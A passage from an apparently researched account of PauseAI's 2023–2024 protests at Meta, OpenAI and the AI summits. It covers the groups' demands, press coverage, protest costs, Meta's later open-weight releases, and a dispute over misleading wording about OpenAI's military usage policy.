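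Elmore already had doubts about the demand while people were discussing the announcement. In a LessWrong comment, she described the Meta protest as "kind of an experiment" in whether she could bring together people who did not all want a pause, which was proving harder than she had expected. Even well-informed people needed a lot of explanation before they saw why publishing weights was dangerous, and the work of explaining this would be of little use for the next campaign. She planned to build the next several events around a pause instead.

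To follow the Meta demand, a passer-by had to know what weights are, why fine-tuning does not protect them, and why something that looks like a gift could be a threat. "Pause AI" requires none of that knowledge. Ngo and Elmore both saw a risk of being misread, but he wanted a more exact claim and she wanted a less specific one. The Meta protest cannot show who was right, because its message was technical but not exact.

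The simpler slogan also risked putting off some supporters. Barnett was willing to protest against the release of weights but opposed trying to stop AI development. Colbourn had welcomed him for that reason, saying that opposition to open-sourcing the most advanced models could attract a broader coalition. Elmore called a pause "automatically a big tent", and it may be one for the general public, but the Meta demand brought in Barnett, who already knew the subject and would probably not have joined a call for a pause.

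### Meta's releases since the protest

Meta kept publishing weights after the protest. In November 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Meta was still giving away Llama's weights and calling the model open source. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, had begun to present this as a contribution to the security of the United States and its allies. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, again with open weights.

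In April 2026, Meta did what the protesters had asked for one model, Muse Spark, by launching it without releasing the weights. Simon Willison, a software developer, noted that people could use the model on Meta's website, but that only selected users could get API access. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described a clean break from the Llama models, which had received a middling reception. There is no evidence that the 2023 protest influenced the decision. Zuckerberg said at the launch that the Muse family would include new open-source models, so the decision was not a change of principle. People who had already downloaded the Llama weights still had them, as the protesters had predicted.

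Meta returned to openness in August. It released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to publish the weights of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg argued in an essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that the United States needed open models to compete with Chinese ones (summarised in Fortune, 2026). Open-source developers had made the first argument in 2023.

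Meta kept the promise on 15 October 2026 by offering the model's weights for download under a licence with some commercial limits, as described in its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion parameters, and people can run it at home on two high-end Apple desktop computers. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by a team at Meta, confirms that this is the promised model.

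Meta now accepts part of what the protesters said. It acknowledged that open weights raise considerations of their own, and tested the model for the most severe risks against its own thresholds. PyTorch explains that Meta gave this version extra safety training because people would run it without the filters used in Meta's own service. On the day of the release, Meta also pointed developers to software for training the model further, which someone could use to try to undo that safety training.

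## The protests of October 2023 and February 2024

Three weeks after the Meta protest, Elmore took part in an international protest. *TOMORROW*, her announcement on the EA Forum (Elmore, 2023), invited readers on 20 October 2023 to "the largest AI Safety protest ever" the next day, in seven places across six countries. The press release on PauseAI's event page (PauseAI, 2023) listed eight countries, adding Jerusalem and Berlin and leaving out Boston, but the sign-up links on the same page matched Elmore's seven places.

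The protesters wanted governments to forbid companies from building a superintelligence, and to apply the rules before training starts, because a new capability is hard to contain once it exists. They asked AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle, and asked the people invited to the British government's AI Safety Summit to put safety ahead of economic growth.

The summit's hosts had already more or less ruled out a pause. PauseAI quoted Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, as saying that a pause "would be premature" and that he did not expect "hard controls". Elmore told The Inside View that officials had alternated for weeks between talking about safety and reassuring industry. She had hoped that governments would cap the computing power used to train models at roughly the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but they did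 not. When Michaël Trazzi asked whether anyone at the summit had talked about the protests, she said the impact was "a lot less clear" than at Meta.

### The San Francisco event

The San Francisco protesters met in a park and wore orange shirts. An attendee who described the afternoon on LessWrong estimated the crowd at 30 to 40, slightly more than at the Meta protest, and guessed that 2,000 to 3,000 people noticed the protest as they walked or drove past over two hours. About one group in four took a flyer, and a few drivers honked in support. But the attendee already knew roughly 80 per cent of the protesters from the Bay Area's rationalist, effective altruist and AI safety circles, and did not think that PauseAI had started an independent protest movement. The attendee thought most of the value would come if the protests grew into something much larger.

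The demand put off some potential recruits. One LessWrong commenter hesitated to share the announcement with regular protesters, expecting them to find a halt to models stronger than GPT-4 "ridiculously lightweight" and to ask why anyone wouldn't also demand that OpenAI delete GPT-4. Another asked why the protesters were targeting the training of larger models and not the chips that make it possible. Elmore was also interested in chips, but thought they would suit later campaigns against companies. She chose limits on computing power for this protest because it was addressed to governments, which could use such limits to stop the next models soonest.

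The day after the protest, Elmore wrote that its true impact was hard to judge but that the events "went well". She was still waiting for press coverage, since most of the coverage of the Meta protest had appeared in the two weeks after it. This protest received much less. By the time of the Inside View interview, she thought the Meta protest had probably been the more successful of the two.

She gave The Inside View two explanations. The novelty of the Meta protest had worn off by October. The conflict was also harder to see than at Meta, because people in a Californian park were expressing solidarity with people in other cities about a meeting in another country. Elmore thought this might have been "too tenuous", although she admitted that she had "not cracked" what interests journalists. The London protest was more central to the story, but even there the target was vague. Foot (2023)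 wrote in a local newspaper report, *New Pause AI demand for moratorium*, that world leaders would meet at a secret location in the capital, although PauseAI had named the venue in its release as Bletchley Park, which is not in London.

Two protests are too few to tell these explanations apart, and they differed in other ways too. Elmore had suspected that journalists came to the first protest because they already disliked Meta. Still, she concluded from the comparison that, in practice, a company makes a clearer target than a summit.

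### What a protest costs

Elmore also called the first two protests successful for their price, which was about $2,000 each, not counting her salary. The attendee who had estimated the crowd objected that the protesters bore most of the cost. Many protesters' time was worth at least $100 an hour, the attendee argued, so the real cost was more than $10,000.

The attendee did not show the calculation. The table below uses the attendee's crowd estimate and adds Elmore's $2,000 to the value of everybody's time.

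| Assumptions | Value of time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 30 people, 2 hours, $100 an hour | $6,000 | $8,000 |
| 40 people, 2 hours, $100 an hour | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| 40 people, 3 hours including travel, $100 an hour | $12,000 | $14,000 |
| 40 people, 2 hours, $50 an hour | $4,000 | $6,000 |

So the objection roughly holds if everyone's time is worth $100 an hour and travel is counted. Other commenters doubted the hourly rate. One asked whether the protesters would really have spent that Saturday earning money. The attendee said that at least one would have, and that the protest, which was more tiring than ordinary work, had probably displaced more than an hour of work for every hour spent there. Another commenter replied that weekend hours worked on top of a full week are worth perhaps half as much as other hours, which gives the last row of the table. This commenter thought the protest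 might not have been a cost at all for people who gave up leisure. The commenter had found it an important experience and, in retrospect, would have paid "quite a bit of money to go".

Elmore agreed that protests take a lot of effort, and answered that this was why she had written "financially cheap". She thought the effort was what made a demonstration persuasive. She guessed that she was the only person the protest had seriously kept from doing something else.

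A donor deciding whether to pay for flyers and signs needs Elmore's figure, while a researcher deciding how to spend Saturday needs something like the attendee's. By either figure, the protest was a cheap way to be noticed. If 2,000 to 3,000 people passed by, as guessed, it cost at most $1 per passer-by in expenses, or $5 using the $10,000 figure. Neither figure includes the organiser's salary, which is a larger cost. When PauseAI US appealed for donations in November 2024, it budgeted $260,000 a year for salaries and only $7,500 to $15,000 for specific events. The salaries also paid for lobbying and other work, but a protest costs much more than $2,000 if somebody has to be employed to organise it.

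### Why OpenAI was next

Elmore told The Inside View that she chose OpenAI partly because of what she had learned in October, but mainly because it was the leading developer and she wanted development to stop.

She also wanted to reach OpenAI's staff. In November 2023 the company's board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and employees had rallied behind him with the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Altman returned within days. Elmore planned to reuse the slogan to tell employees that if this was no longer the company they had joined, they could leave or agitate from within. She thought they had enormous salaries, interesting work and everyone's admiration, and that a protest could threaten only the admiration. Trazzi doubted that this would work, because many employees seemed to have concluded from the November crisis that the board's concern for safety was holding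 them back. Elmore conceded that disapproval from her older volunteers might not trouble them much. The people whose opinion would matter to them were in the AI safety community, and many of that community's leaders worked at these companies.

By this time Elmore thought she had been wrong to build each protest around a news event, with its own documents and carefully argued demand. As far as she could tell, small demands had not brought in anyone new, and making one felt "very performative" when she knew the company would refuse. She wanted protests that were easy to repeat, where people could turn up with a homemade sign, without a briefing, and tell the leading AI developer to pause. She had planned the OpenAI protest this way about six weeks ahead.

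On 10 January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, and a week later the press reported that OpenAI was taking the Pentagon as a client. Elmore made reversing these decisions her small ask and put it at the top of the press release.

Trazzi told Elmore in the interview that it seemed risky to accuse a company over a relationship whose nature neither of them knew. She asked whether they should wait to be sure when companies deliberately kept such things from the public. A listener called Max pointed out that OpenAI was supposedly providing cybersecurity tools and had said it would not make weapons. Max still thought the change worth protesting, because a company that meets no resistance to a small step will take another. Elmore replied that the protest need not argue that military work was wrong and could simply object to OpenAI changing its charter.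 OpenAI had not changed its charter, though the rest of the story was true.

### The charter and the usage policy

OpenAI had changed its usage policy, which governs how customers may use its products, but not its charter, which sets out its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

Elmore explained the mistake the day after the protest. She had quoted the charter early in drafting the press release and then started using the word "charter" for both documents. Her proofreaders missed it because the sentence still made sense. She repeated the mistake aloud in several places, including the Inside View interview, and partly convinced herself that OpenAI had broken a much more serious commitment than it had.

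When Elmore noticed the error, she spent hours tracking down where the claim had appeared and who might have repeated it. She replaced "charter" with "usage policy" and added a note saying an earlier version had been wrong. She also told the protesters' group chat that the true story was much less bad, but that the protest would go ahead because she had planned it before the military story arose. She could not reach people who had only seen a flyer or the public event page.

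The protest began at 4.30 p.m. on 12 February, as employees were leaving work. VentureBeat counted dozens of protesters. Elmore's co-organiser was Sam Kirchner of the group No AGI. Unlike PauseAI, No AGI opposed artificial general intelligence even if it could be made safe. Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI / No AGI Protest @ OpenAI San Francisco*, which preserves a copy of the event page, reports that PauseAI later stated, following security threats, that it had no affiliation with the group.

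The page lists coverage by Bloomberg, ReadWrite and VentureBeat, so protesting at a company again brought back some of the press. Elmore believed that most onlookers would learn only "Pause AI" from a protest. The coverage only partly supports this. VentureBeat began with the demand to halt development but also reprinted the event page's complaint about the Pentagon, without saying what the Pentagon work was. The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* called artificial general intelligence the protesters' main concern and mentioned that the Pentagon projects were reportedly about cybersecurity.

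### Samin's charge

Mikhail Samin, who had attended the protest, accepted that the word "charter" was an honest mistake and that Elmore had corrected it, but he objected to the text that remained. The corrected page stated that OpenAI had deleted its ban on military uses, that it "then" took the Pentagon as a client, and that nobody could trust a company that revised its ethical boundaries "out of convenience". Samin (2024) pointed out in *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* that the known work consisted of open-source cybersecurity tools, made with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and talks about preventing suicide among veterans. OpenAI's policy still prohibited using its services to develop weapons or injure people.

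Samin had some evidence that readers had misunderstood. The day after the protest, he spoke to three participants who were surprised to learn what the work was, though all three would gladly have joined a general protest against OpenAI. A housemate lost interest in going after hearing the details. Samin also reported that three or four pro-Palestinian activists had come to oppose military uses of AI that they thought might be helping Israel. He proposed, as a test for organisers, that learning more about the facts should make people more willing to attend.

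He also argued that the policy change had not made the Pentagon work possible. The policy covered OpenAI's publicly available service, and the company could always have signed a separate agreement with the military on other terms. Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, illustrated the point in the comments under Samin's post. If LessWrong's terms prohibited users from sending its servers too many requests, the site would not be promising to turn away everyone who did, and it has made exceptions for search engines. Terms of service are mostly promises by users to a company, so a company that changes them has not usually broken a promise. This weakened the accusation of hypocrisy, which Elmore was still making after the correction. On the day of the protest, she asked VentureBeat what the policies were for if they did not restrict OpenAI.

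Habryka had gone to an earlier PauseAI protest but stayed away from this one, because Habryka did not think that OpenAI's dealings with the military added much to existential risk, and disliked the idea that attending a protest for a pause would count as support for a different cause. The smaller demand about military work drove away somebody who might have come to a protest for a pause, which is a better argument against tying protests to news events than Elmore herself had given.

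### False, misleading or deceptive

The quarrel was hard to follow because people used "false", "misleading" and "deceptive" almost interchangeably. A statement is false if it does not match the facts. It is misleading if it leaves a reasonable reader with a wrong belief, even if every word of it is true. It is deceptive only if the person using it meant to create that belief or knew that it would.

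The claim about the charter was false. Whether the corrected text was misleading depends on the reader. In a comment under Samin's post, Jason described a reader who knew nothing about AI safety. This reader would see "military and warfare" in one sentence and the Pentagon in the next, and would assume that the work was military in the ordinary sense. Jason wrote that the reader would probably stop listening to the organisation after learning the truth. His argument applies whether the page said "charter" or "usage policy".

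Elmore had at first been baffled by the charge, and asked Samin whether he really meant that mentioning a Pentagon contract was deceptive because people would assume it involved weapons. An hour and a half later, she told Jason that she had been "probably pretty out of touch with how a naive reader would interpret it". She and her proofreaders knew the subject too well to see the problem. She had said elsewhere that OpenAI still banned weapons, in order to ask whether it would drop that rule next. In a later comment, she said she would have removed the language about hypocrisy if she had been thinking clearly, but she was busy with logistics and rushed to fix the one word.

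Elmore did not concede that opposing military work was a bad choice for a small demand. She wrote that cybersecurity was "a foot in the door", and people who do not want AI weapons can reasonably object to the first contract. Her fear looks better founded now than it did then. Local News Matters (2026) reported that a crowd picketed OpenAI's headquarters in March 2026 over a new deal with the Department of Defense. But readers in 2024 needed to know what the first contract was for to weigh that fear properly.

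Elmore denied any intent to deceive. Samin initially wrote that he was not accusing her personally, and that the community as a whole had known the facts and let the wording stand. Jason suggested "misleading" instead, since deception requires a deceiver, and Elmore said that this would have satisfied her. Samin kept his original term, and later moved towards thinking that the organisers had known what impression they were giving.

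Samin's best evidence is a warning he says he gave Elmore on 31 January that her wording might mislead people who lacked the context. Elmore recalled telling him a few weeks before the protest that she had made her decisions and did not need more of his input, but Samin denies that she said so. The commenter Lucie Philippon thought it more likely that she had tried to say it and he had not understood. Samin offered to show the messages to anyone who asked, and to publish them if Elmore agreed. Together with Max's remark in the interview, the warning suggests that Elmore had heard before the protest both the relevant facts and the concern that readers might get them wrong. That makes the text careless but not deceptive, because she seems to have thought Samin was asking for more detail than a flyer can hold, or defending the Pentagon work itself.

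### Who should check the message

Samin wanted effective altruists to develop fact-checking and stronger norms against people acting alone, to prevent misleading messages in future. Another commenter, JWS, called the affair "a massive storm in a teacup" and asked whether anybody wanted a central body to scan every press release. JWS wrote that communities enforce their norms by arguing about them, and that this was already happening.

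Elmore refused outright. She wrote that PauseAI US was not an effective altruist organisation and would neither seek the movement's approval nor submit to its mechanisms. She said that she had fallen short of her own standards of accuracy, and that those were the standards she would hold PauseAI US to. Volunteers had checked her text until then, but she decided that her first employee would review all communications so that somebody "super familiar" with the work could catch content errors.

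This would probably have caught the charter error, which required a reader who knew the difference between the two documents. It would have been less likely to catch the problem Jason described, which Elmore blamed on proofreaders who were too familiar with the subject. A quick read by someone new to the subject might have been more useful there.

### Later in 2024

PauseAI targeted a summit again that May, protesting a week before governments met in Seoul. In *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, written for TIME, Gordon (2024) reported protests in thirteen countries, although the one in London drew only about 20 people. Wired also covered the protests that day, so protests about a distant summit can still get press coverage. Elmore told Wired, as quoted by Slashdot, that she wanted to be "the moderate base" for other organisations in the field. PauseAI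 US kept using both kinds of target. In a funding appeal that November, Elmore invited people to a protest at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and wrote that other protests supported international cooperation.
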